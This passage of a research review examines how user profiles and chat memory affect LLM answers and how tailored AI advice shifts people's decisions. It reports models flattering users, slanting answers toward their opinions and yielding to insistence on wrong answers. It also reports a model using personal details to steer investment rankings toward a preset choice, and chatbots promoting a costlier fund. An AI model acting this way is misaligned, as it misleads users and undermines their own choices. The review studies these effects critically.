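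Suppose the model's activity consists of only two numbers, and the model answers "yes" when the first one is positive. Without any history, the activity is (0.4, 0), so the model answers "yes". If the history shifts the activity by (0, 0.8), the answer doesn't change. If the history shifts it by (−0.6, 0.8), the activity becomes (−0.2, 0.8) and the model answers "no", even though the history contained no evidence about the question.

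To measure such errors, Sun and colleagues assembled 1,000 questions for 500 users with long chat histories. Half the questions were about the user's earlier conversations. The other half were factual questions on similar topics that didn't depend on those conversations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen2.5, with four ways of supplying the history. The models answered between 8.8% and 40.4% of the factual questions correctly.

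These figures don't show how often memory makes an ordinary answer wrong. The researchers chose questions that were likely to cause confusion, and the prompts told the models to answer from the chat history, even when it contained nothing relevant. That instruction may have caused some of the errors. The main comparison also didn't test the models without a chat history, so it doesn't measure how much the history reduced accuracy.

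In Llama, adding the history changed the final layer's activity more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't establish it, because a wrong answer also contains different words, which would change the activity anyway.

Sun and colleagues also simulated the effect on learning. Very small models played students and questioned a larger model about facts they didn't know. Students whose teacher had a user's history scored 10.5% lower on average, apparently in percentage points. However, the ordinary teacher was told to explain facts in detail, as if to a beginner, while the personalised one was told to answer concisely from the chat history. That difference could account for much of the gap.

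### Irrelevant additions and missing options

A user profile can make an answer worse without making it false. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained two measures of national income, then compared one of them to crime statistics because the user was a retired police officer. In another, it explained what a balance sheet shows, then suggested counselling services to a user who had recently become a parent.

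Wang and colleagues scored 13 models on three measures from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The first is how well a model avoids irrelevant personal references. The second is the percentage of useful options that its advice includes, and the third is how well it avoids slanting an answer towards the user's opinions. The table shows scores for eight models when they were given a user profile, followed by averages for all 13.

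| Model | Avoids irrelevant references | Includes useful options | Avoids slanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 97.3 | 46.9 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 34.2 | 10.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 40.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8 | 47.1 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 37.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.0 | 50.4 | 46.5 |
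| Average with a profile | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Average without a profile | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |

OpenAI's models rarely added irrelevant details, while Anthropic's often did. Google's two models in the table differed widely in how often they did. When the models also had access to past conversations, the average scores were 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points lower than without any user information. These points are on the researchers' own scales and don't measure lost accuracy.

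The missing options matter most for advice. Wang and colleagues collected every suggestion a model made to 50 invented users, had another model judge which ones would be useful to each user, and counted how many of those the user received. When asked about ways to earn extra income, the model suggested online surveys and small digital tasks more often to users aged 22 or under, and selling crafts more often to women. It was less likely to suggest consulting to users in poor health.

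A shorter list isn't always worse, because most people don't want every possible suggestion. Human raters found the advice about equally useful with a profile (4.5 out of 5) and without one (4.6). But someone reading a sensible list of crafts to sell may not notice that consulting is missing.

### Changes in reasoning when no answer is correct

Many requests for advice have no correct answer to check, so *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in the reasoning that models write down. The researchers collected 422 questions on topics such as careers, money and ethics, which three reviewers agreed did not depend on who was asking. They put a statement about the user before each question, giving one of ten attributes such as age, occupation or disability. They also removed the 13% of question and attribute combinations in which reviewers thought the attribute might be relevant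 after all.

A language model then labelled each reasoning step by the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm, getting a task done or attending to someone's feelings. To compare two answers, the researchers lined up the two sets of labels to produce the fewest mismatches, allowing one step to match several. The drift score is the number of mismatches divided by the number of steps in the longer answer. Suppose the steps are labelled harm, harm, task and fairness without user information, and harm, feelings, task and fairness with it. One mismatch in four steps gives a score of 0.25.

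The researchers compared the drift with the normal variation between answers to the same question. Every attribute increased drift in all four models, by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. The effects were larger in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 4B than in GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1. The transgender and disability attributes usually had some of the largest effects. Meaningless additions such as extra punctuation had no significant effect in the two models used to validate the method.

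This is good evidence that the statements affected the written reasoning, but not that they made it worse. The final answers often remained plausible, although Fang and colleagues report that people found them less helpful and less focused. Punctuation is also a weak control. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as a house number, would have tested whether identity matters more than other details.

### Sycophancy in advice and debate

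A profile could also make a model more sycophantic. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested this with nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 invented people from random combinations of demographic details, personality traits and levels of intelligence. The models answered each question with and without one of these descriptions, and GPT-4o mini compared the two answers.

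The first two tasks used questions from Reddit. One set asked for personal advice, and the other asked whether the user was to blame in a dispute. Reddit's readers had decided that the user was to blame in every dispute. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini judged that the personalised answer showed more of each behaviour, so 50% means the description made no difference.

| What the personalised answer did more | Personal advice | Disputes |
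|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's emotions | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Used tentative wording | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepted the user's view of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Held the user responsible | not tested | 50.3% |

Emotional validation increased on average in both tasks, though the increase was significant in only six of the nine models for advice and seven for disputes. Sympathy alone isn't sycophancy, and the models blamed users about as often as before. When giving advice, eight of the nine challenged the user's view of the problem more often.

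Kelley and Riedl treat this as greater independence, and in one sense it is, but more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean better advice. The models often based their challenges on the user's supposed traits, which were random. A model that tells an anxious user that the real problem is fear of failure may be disagreeing only because of a stereotype.

In debates, models defended their positions less firmly when they had a description of the user. Each model defended an assigned position on one of 100 topics, and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed. When the user disagreed, GPT-4o mini rated the personalised reply as more open and less confident than the unpersonalised one 72.6% of the time. In a further test with Qwen3 235B, replacing the description with a passage of similar length about Washington, D.C. had no effect, while a sentence or two of demographic details had almost as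 much effect as a full description.

A more tentative reply can still defend the same position, so the researchers also ran ten-round debates with Qwen3 235B to see whether it would change sides. Telling the model about its opponent did not make it change sides significantly more often. It did so more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, and when a user wanted an easy option that conflicted with a long-term goal. In the debates, the model was allowed to reconsider if an argument was compelling, and personal experience can be relevant evidence, so not every change of position was sycophantic.

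The final test used law and philosophy questions with correct answers, and the user claimed to believe strongly in a wrong answer. Kelley and Riedl found that adding a description of the user did not systematically make the models more likely to agree. Instead, the user's insistence drew them towards the wrong answer.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The content of a profile seems to matter more than whether there is one. Kelley and Riedl's descriptions covered who the users were, while Wang and colleagues' profiles could include an opinion on the subject of the question, which makes it much easier for a model to produce an answer that pleases the user. For example, when a user who found German idealist philosophy deliberately obscure asked about Hegel, GPT-5.4 replied that Hegel often seemed to "turn insight into fog". When the researchers reversed such preferences, 94.8%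 of the answers changed to the opposite side.

The factual tests differ in a similar way. The histories used by Sun and colleagues were close enough in topic to the questions for a model to mistake them for evidence, whereas a random description is easier to ignore. None of these studies followed real users whose chatbot had built up a memory of them over months. Such a memory may contain more useful information than a random description, but also more material that resembles the question without answering it.

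Model size doesn't consistently explain the differences between models. Larger versions of Qwen3 added fewer irrelevant personal details, with scores rising from 46.8 for the 4B model to 60.0 for the 32B model. But GPT-5.4 mini did better than GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The worst factual results come from small open models released in 2024 and are a poor guide to current commercial chatbots.

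Most of the results also depend on automated judges. In Kelley and Riedl's comparisons, a slightly more sympathetic answer counts as much as a far more sympathetic one, so the 65.8% figure measures how often the answers differed in that direction but not by how much. Wang and colleagues had six people check 102 judgments and found 84% to 90% agreement with the model. But for two of the three measures, the checkers assessed the model's score and explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had scored the answers themselves.

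### What the remedies fix and what they preserve

The simplest remedy is to filter out irrelevant information. Wang and colleagues asked models to consider, before answering, whether the profile and past conversations were necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The instruction did much less to restore missing options. GPT-5.4 mini's score for including them rose from 39.1 to 45.4, but it was 86.5 when the model had no user information. Slanted answers became less common but remained frequent. These scores don't show whether the models still used personal information when it was helpful.

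Sun and colleagues measured both sides of that trade-off. Their method steers the model's internal activity in one layer, where the history strongly affects the probability of the correct answer. A simple classifier estimates the risk that the history is interfering with a fact. Soft steering pushes the activity towards its usual pattern for factual questions if the risk is above 50%, and towards the pattern for personal questions otherwise. Hard steering subtracts the whole shift v_u when the risk passes a threshold. The mixed version uses soft steering below the threshold and hard steering above it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it could look up past conversations.

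| Method | Factual questions correct | Personal questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8.8% | 35.6% |
| Soft steering | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Hard steering | 80.8% | 25.6% |
| Mixed steering | 80.4% | 34.8% |

Mixed steering preserved most of the personalisation, lowering performance on personal questions by at most 3.6 percentage points across all the models and ways of supplying the history. But subtracting v_u effectively removes the history's effect on that layer, so a system might do as well by leaving the history out of the prompt for factual questions.

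The question alone may be enough to decide when to do that. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, compared ways of choosing between two kinds of memory. A small classifier given only the question chose better than every method that used the answering model's probabilities.

PersonaDual trains a model to choose between a general and a personalised way of reasoning. During training, the model writes four answers to each question in each mode. Each answer receives a reward r, and μ is the average reward in a mode. The training signal for an answer adds its advantage over its own mode's average to that mode's advantage over the other:

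(r − μ_own) + (μ_own − μ_other) = r − μ_other

In effect, training compares each answer's score with the average score in the other mode. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, and three of four personalised answers are correct but only one of four general answers is. A correct personalised answer gets a signal of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and a correct general answer gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The model therefore learns to prefer the personalised mode for similar questions.

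Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B in this way and tested it on five sets of factual and mathematical questions. It scored 54.7% with no user description, 54.0% with an unrelated one and 57.5% with one written to fit the question. The gain of "nearly 3%" is the difference of 2.8 percentage points between the first and last scores. Training also raised the model's accuracy in choosing replies that suited a user, from 70.9% to 77.3%.

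Switching modes explains little of this success. When the researchers forced the trained model to use the general mode for every question, it scored 54.0% with unrelated descriptions and 56.8% with fitting ones. Forcing the personalised mode gave almost identical results. Most of the benefit seems to come from the training itself, which taught the model to handle irrelevant descriptions in either mode. The method also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on mathematics problems by about four points.

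Fang and colleagues trained three small models to keep their reasoning stable when the prompt contained irrelevant user information. This reduced drift, but the side effects varied. The best version of Qwen3 4B cut the drift score from 0.242 to 0.204 and improved slightly at mathematics, but its score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 52.9% to 46.8%. Human raters found that another training method made Phi-4-mini more helpful, but also increased how often the irrelevant information distracted it by 15.4 percentage points. A lower drift score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model ignores irrelevant information.

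The way a system stores information also affects how often it invents facts about the user. Using 50 artificial users, Deng compared a memory trained into the model itself with one that looks up past conversations. When asked about something the user had never mentioned, the trained memory correctly identified this 8.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% for the lookup system, which had been instructed to say when it found nothing relevant. A similar instruction raised the trained memory's figure to 53.3%. But the trained memory recalled more of what users had actually said. Removing part of it reduced the inventions but also made the model forget more real facts.

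All these remedies are easiest to apply when a question is either factual or personal, and the tests of them focused on questwhere facts and personal information could be kept apart. Someone with kidney disease who asks whether a painkiller is safe needs an answer that uses both the medical facts and the diagnosis. A filter that removes the diagnosis could make the answer dangerous.

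## What personalised advice does to people's decisions

Advice matters only if someone acts on it, and most research on personalisation stops at what the model writes. Studies that go on to measure people's reactions and choices look at four outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- *Liking the advice.* The person finds it useful, trustworthy or pleasant.
- *Following it.* The person does what it recommends, or says so.
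- *Choosing correctly.* The person picks the option that is better whatever their tastes, such as the cheaper of two identical funds.
- *Choosing in line with one's own values.* The person picks the option that best fits what matters to them on reflection.

Suppose a chatbot persuades the saver who wants to buy a flat in three years to put everything into shares by telling her that she is young and ambitious. She may like this advice and follow it, even though it doesn't fit her priorities. If the recommended fund also charges twice as much as an identical one, she has chosen incorrectly as well. Only the fit with her priorities and the correctness of her choice measure decision quality.

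### Whether people follow tailored advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. For half of those discussing a problem, the model had their demographics, their questionnaire answers and their answers to questions about the problem.

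Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people who had received personalised advice said they had followed it, compared with 73.6% of those whose advice was not personalised. The difference is small, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about eight percentage points. The personalised group also reported slightly higher well-being than the other advice group, but no higher than people who had talked about hobbies did. Discussing a problem had initially lowered people's well-being relative to chatting about hobbies, and Luettgau and colleagues think personal information probably offset this effect instead of adding a benefit. The model had information about both the person's problem and their demographics, so the trial can't show which information made the difference.

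In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and no personal information for the third. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent or useful. Those ratings rose over the five days in all three groups.

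After the first conversation, people with a personalised chatbot reported being less inclined to take its advice than people with a non-personalised one. Both personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to personalise, which may have changed how they wrote. People may also find a chatbot intrusive when it seems to know too much, but this is less likely to explain the result for the chatbot with a memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. By the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably.

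To find out whether people followed advice, Luettgau and colleagues asked them weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each conversation. The British participants chose which area of their lives to discuss, whereas the others were given a topic each day, which may not have been one they needed help with. Both trials relied on people's own reports, and neither tested whether the advice was right.

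### Steering people between comparable options

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested how personalisation affects a preference-sensitive decision. They asked 240 Americans with experience of the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Participants saw real market data, without the companies' names, and an argument for and against each company. Between them, they gave all six possible rankings.

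Each participant then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking of its own, and ranked them again. The researchers had fixed the AI's ranking in advance by rotating through the six possibilities, so it had nothing to do with the participant's situation or first choice. They varied two kinds of personalisation independently, with 60 people in each of the four combinations:

- *Tailored arguments.* The model received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and values. Every reply had to connect the argument to at least one fact about the participant's life. Someone who valued stability might read that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".
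- *Tailored style.* The model matched its tone, punctuation and length to the participant's personality scores, for instance by using exclamation marks with extraverts.

The evidence, the order of the arguments and the method for assigning the AI's ranking were the same throughout. To measure movement, Rahman and colleagues added up how many places each company would have to move to turn one ranking into the other. If the AI favours A, B, C and the participant starts with B, A, C, then A and B are each one place away, so the distance is 2. A participant who switches to A, B, C has moved 2 towards the AI. The largest possible distance is 4. The table shows the effect of tailored arguments.

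| Outcome | Without tailored arguments | With tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Quality of the AI's replies (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Shift in willingness to invest, towards the AI's favourite | 27.4 | 27.6 |

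Tailored arguments changed many more rankings but did not detectably change any of seven ratings of the AI, which included trust, intelligence and likeability. A company relying on satisfaction surveys would therefore have missed the effect. Participants noticed that the AI had influenced them, but this awareness evidently didn't prevent the influence.

Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. The shift in the last row is the change in this rating for the AI's first choice minus the change for its last. However, this shift was practically the same with and without tailored arguments. Tailoring may therefore have changed rankings where participants had only a slight preference between companies, without making them much keener to invest. Even with neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% of participants changed their ranking, so the AI had influence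 without tailoring.

Tailored style did not reliably change people's rankings. With it, 53.3% of people changed their rankings, compared with 40.8% without it, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. Participants noticed the tailored style much less than the tailored arguments, so a more obvious version might have had a larger effect.

The experiment shows that the AI influenced participants' rankings, but not whether the new rankings were better or worse. No ranking was objectively correct, and the AI would have used the same person's job and values to defend whichever one the rotation assigned, so a participant's move towards its ranking doesn't show that she had discovered what suited her. It also doesn't show that the AI misled her, since she may have changed her mind only when an argument raised something she cared about. To tell these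 apart, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of which ranking best fitted each participant's priorities.

People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved towards it the most, partly because they had more room to move. They also rated the AI's ranking as less correct, so people can be influenced by advice they doubt. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people might change their rankings less with their own money at stake. Because the profiles combined demographics with values, the experiment can't show which of the two made the arguments persuasive.

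### When one option is correct

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a decision with a correct answer. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. If someone invests an amount x in every period, the final value is proportional to

(x − β) × (1 − α)

where β is the fee for each purchase and α is the share of the fund that the provider takes at the end.

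Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and 3% at the end, while fund B charges $3 and 1%. Each $50 purchase leaves about $47.50 in A (49 × 0.97) and $46.50 in B (47 × 0.99), so A is better. Each $200 purchase leaves about $193 in A and $195 in B, so B is better. The funds break even at $100 per purchase. The index affects both equally, so the right choice doesn't depend on the market's performance or the investor's attitude to risk.

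Researchers randomly picked one of two funds for a chatbot to promote. Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered that share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Lay people who were paid to promote a fund had smaller effects in both directions. Presenting the chatbot as the service of a bank with a financial interest in the choice did not weaken its influence.

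This experiment shows that persuasive advice improves decisions only when it recommends the right thing. It doesn't measure the effect of tailoring, because the advice wasn't personalised. But if tailored arguments make a chatbot more persuasive, as they did in the stock experiment, they should make good advice more helpful and bad advice more harmful.

### Advisors that share a person's values

An advisor can match someone's values in what it recommends or in the reasons it gives. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which kind of match people prefer. Their 121 British and American participants first completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors.

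One dilemma is whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a presentation. The researchers assumed that going better fits the values of someone who puts caring for others above achievement. The first advisor tells such a person to go because being there shows that she cares, so both the decision and the reason match her values. The second also tells her to go, but because it will strengthen her reputation. The third tells her to stay at home, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending herself.

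When participants chose which advisor they would ask about a similar decision, the third kind received 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the advisor that matched their values fully and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative to their own view if it starts from values they share.

A simpler explanation is that participants picked an advisor that agreed with them about what to do, whatever its reasons. The researchers inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire, and people don't always decide as their general values would suggest. Suppose the questionnaire predicted the decision correctly 60% of the time. In those cases, two advisors would have agreed with the participant, and each would have received about half of the choices. In the other 40%, only the third advisor would have agreed. The third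 advisor would then have received 40% of all choices and the other two about 30% each, which is almost exactly what the study found. Asking participants for their own decision first would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Participants then imagined using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. They no longer preferred the third advisor, and no other was reliably the favourite. Participants refused all three 12% of the time when they could consult one, 27% when an advisor would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, because both used the same six tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, while drafting involved different situations.

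People with clearer priorities were also more likely to turn down help with drafting. The third with the strongest value priorities refused it 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. Someone can share an advisor's values and still not want it to act for them. The study measured which advisors people preferred, not which decisions they made or whether those decisions served them well.

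### Culturally adapted treatment and health advice

The strongest evidence that tailoring can help comes from health care, where researchers have adapted psychological treatments to particular cultures and measured patients' symptoms. They may translate a treatment, use familiar metaphors, incorporate religious beliefs or choose a therapist from the patient's community.

*The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 trials with 4,787 participants. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments for depressive disorders* (2013) combined 16 studies of depression, and *Promising Directions* (2024) covered support for people with advanced cancer. *A two-way street* (2013) summarised several earlier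 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

The table gives effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups' average results in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All the figures favour the adapted treatments.

| Review | Outcome | Effect size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakif and colleagues | Anxiety | 0.86 | Mostly usual care or a waiting list |
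| *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations* | Depression | 0.72 | Various control groups |
| *Promising Directions* | Quality of life with advanced cancer | 0.84 | Control groups |
| *A two-way street* | Mental health, in earlier meta-analyses | 0.21 to 0.46 | Unadapted treatment, placebo, waiting list or usual care |

These figures are less precise than they look, because the plausible range for the effect on anxiety runs from 0.07 to 1.66 and results varied widely between trials. In the same review, the average effect on depression was not statistically significant.

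Most of these comparisons measure the treatment and the adaptation together. Suppose a therapy reduces anxiety by 0.6 standard deviations in its original form and by 0.8 after adaptation. A trial that compares the adapted version with a waiting list will find an effect of 0.8, although the adaptation contributed only 0.2. To measure that contribution, researchers need to compare the original and adapted versions in similar groups of patients.

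Some evidence suggests that adaptation itself helps. *Community cognitive interviewing to inform local adaptations of an e-mental health intervention in Lebanon* (2018) cites two meta-analyses that found larger effects for adapted treatments than for unadapted ones. *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders* (2016), a review of self-help with little or no support from a therapist, found that more thoroughly adapted programmes had larger effects. However, these programmes may also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their design. In the cancer review, deeper adaptation did better than translation alone only for quality of life.

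Digital programmes have a weaker record. *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions* (Balci, Spanhel and colleagues, 2022) combined 13 randomised trials of culturally adapted programmes that encourage healthy habits. According to *Challenges in implementing cultural adaptations of digital health interventions* (2024), the adapted programmes did no better than the control groups, except in increasing physical activity in the long term. The same article describes a review of 55 studies of adapted digital programmes for mental disorders. None of the studies compared the adapted programme directly with the original.

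Whether a programme aims at treatment or prevention may explain part of the difference. *Assessing the efficacy of a culturally adapted cognitive behavioural internet-delivered treatment for depression* (2018) cites a meta-analysis in which culturally adapted programmes had an average effect of 0.76 for treatment and 0.25 for prevention. People already in distress have more room to improve. The depth of adaptation may also matter, since nine of Balci and colleagues' 13 trials changed only visible features such as language.

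These reviews cover programmes that people adapted for a group in advance, often over many months, so their results don't transfer directly to a chatbot that adapts each answer. In the depression review, most of the changes were to the language, the setting and the therapist. Telling a chatbot that a patient is Turkish may lead it to guess at her values, which isn't necessary when offering her therapy in a language she speaks.

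### Health leaflets, political messages and real donations

Tailoring has also helped to change everyday health behaviour, according to a review of 57 studies cited by Rahman and colleagues. The studies looked at printed health materials personalised to readers' demographics, behaviour and psychology. A leaflet for a smoker, for example, can address how much she smokes and what happened when she last tried to stop. These details affect which advice is practical, so the benefit can't be credited to demographics alone.

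Tailoring political messages has mostly done little to make them more persuasive. Rahman and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI-written messages tailored to people's demographics and political views were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which personalising political arguments had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. A person's age or gender rarely affects whether an argument about tax or immigration is sound, and a good argument may persuade most people without tailoring.

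The evidence on persuasion is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues describe work by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched marketing, political and health messages to people's psychological profiles. The matched messages were more persuasive and increased outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. These studies measured persuasion, so they don't show whether people made better decisions.

Advice can also seem excellent without changing what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Participants knew that if they won, the researchers would carry out their decision. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and the rest had no discussion.

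People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the evidence that AI advice had no effect is weak. When AI advice was compared with no advice, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the advice had no effect as if it had one.

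Sycophancy may explain why the AI's advice had so little effect. The AI endorsed what the user was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversations with users, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the user's perspective. The study compared AI advice, human advice and no advice. It didn't compare tailored with untailored advice, so it can't show that personalisation has no effect on donations.

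### When tailoring helps and when it steers

The table shows which outcomes the six experiments measured. Following includes what people said they had done or would do.

| Experiment | Tailored against untailored advice | Liking | Following or influence | Choosing correctly | Choosing in line with own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
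| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Greubel and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Park and colleagues | Different kinds of match | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maier and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Tailoring looks most useful when it removes an obstacle to help that a person already wants. A patient with anxiety wants to feel less anxious, and a therapist who speaks her language makes that easier. Researchers can check whether her symptoms improved. Information about the user's own problem may have helped in a similar way in the British trial, although the benefit was small.

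Tailoring has less room to improve advice when personal details have little bearing on the question, as in many political arguments. It can also make no difference if a chatbot without a profile learns what it needs during the conversation. This may be why people in the five-day trial found the unpersonalised chatbot just as useful.

In the clearest case of steering, the options were comparable and the AI had already chosen which one to recommend. It used participants' details only to tailor its argument for that option. A good adviser instead finds out what someone needs before deciding what to recommend. A user can't easily tell this kind of advice from a sales pitch, because both mention her job, income and plans.

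These comparisons are tentative because the studies differ in subject, model, length and how they tailored the advice. None of the six experiments tested whether tailored advice led people to the correct option, or to the one that best fitted their own values. The simulations of lifetime financial advice didn't test this either, because they assumed that people would follow the model's advice.

In a more informative trial, researchers would first ask people about their priorities, then randomly assign them to receive untailored advice, advice based on a demographic profile, or advice based on their stated priorities. The decisions would have real consequences, and some would have a correct answer. Months later, the researchers could check what people had done, how it had turned out and whether they would make the same choice again.
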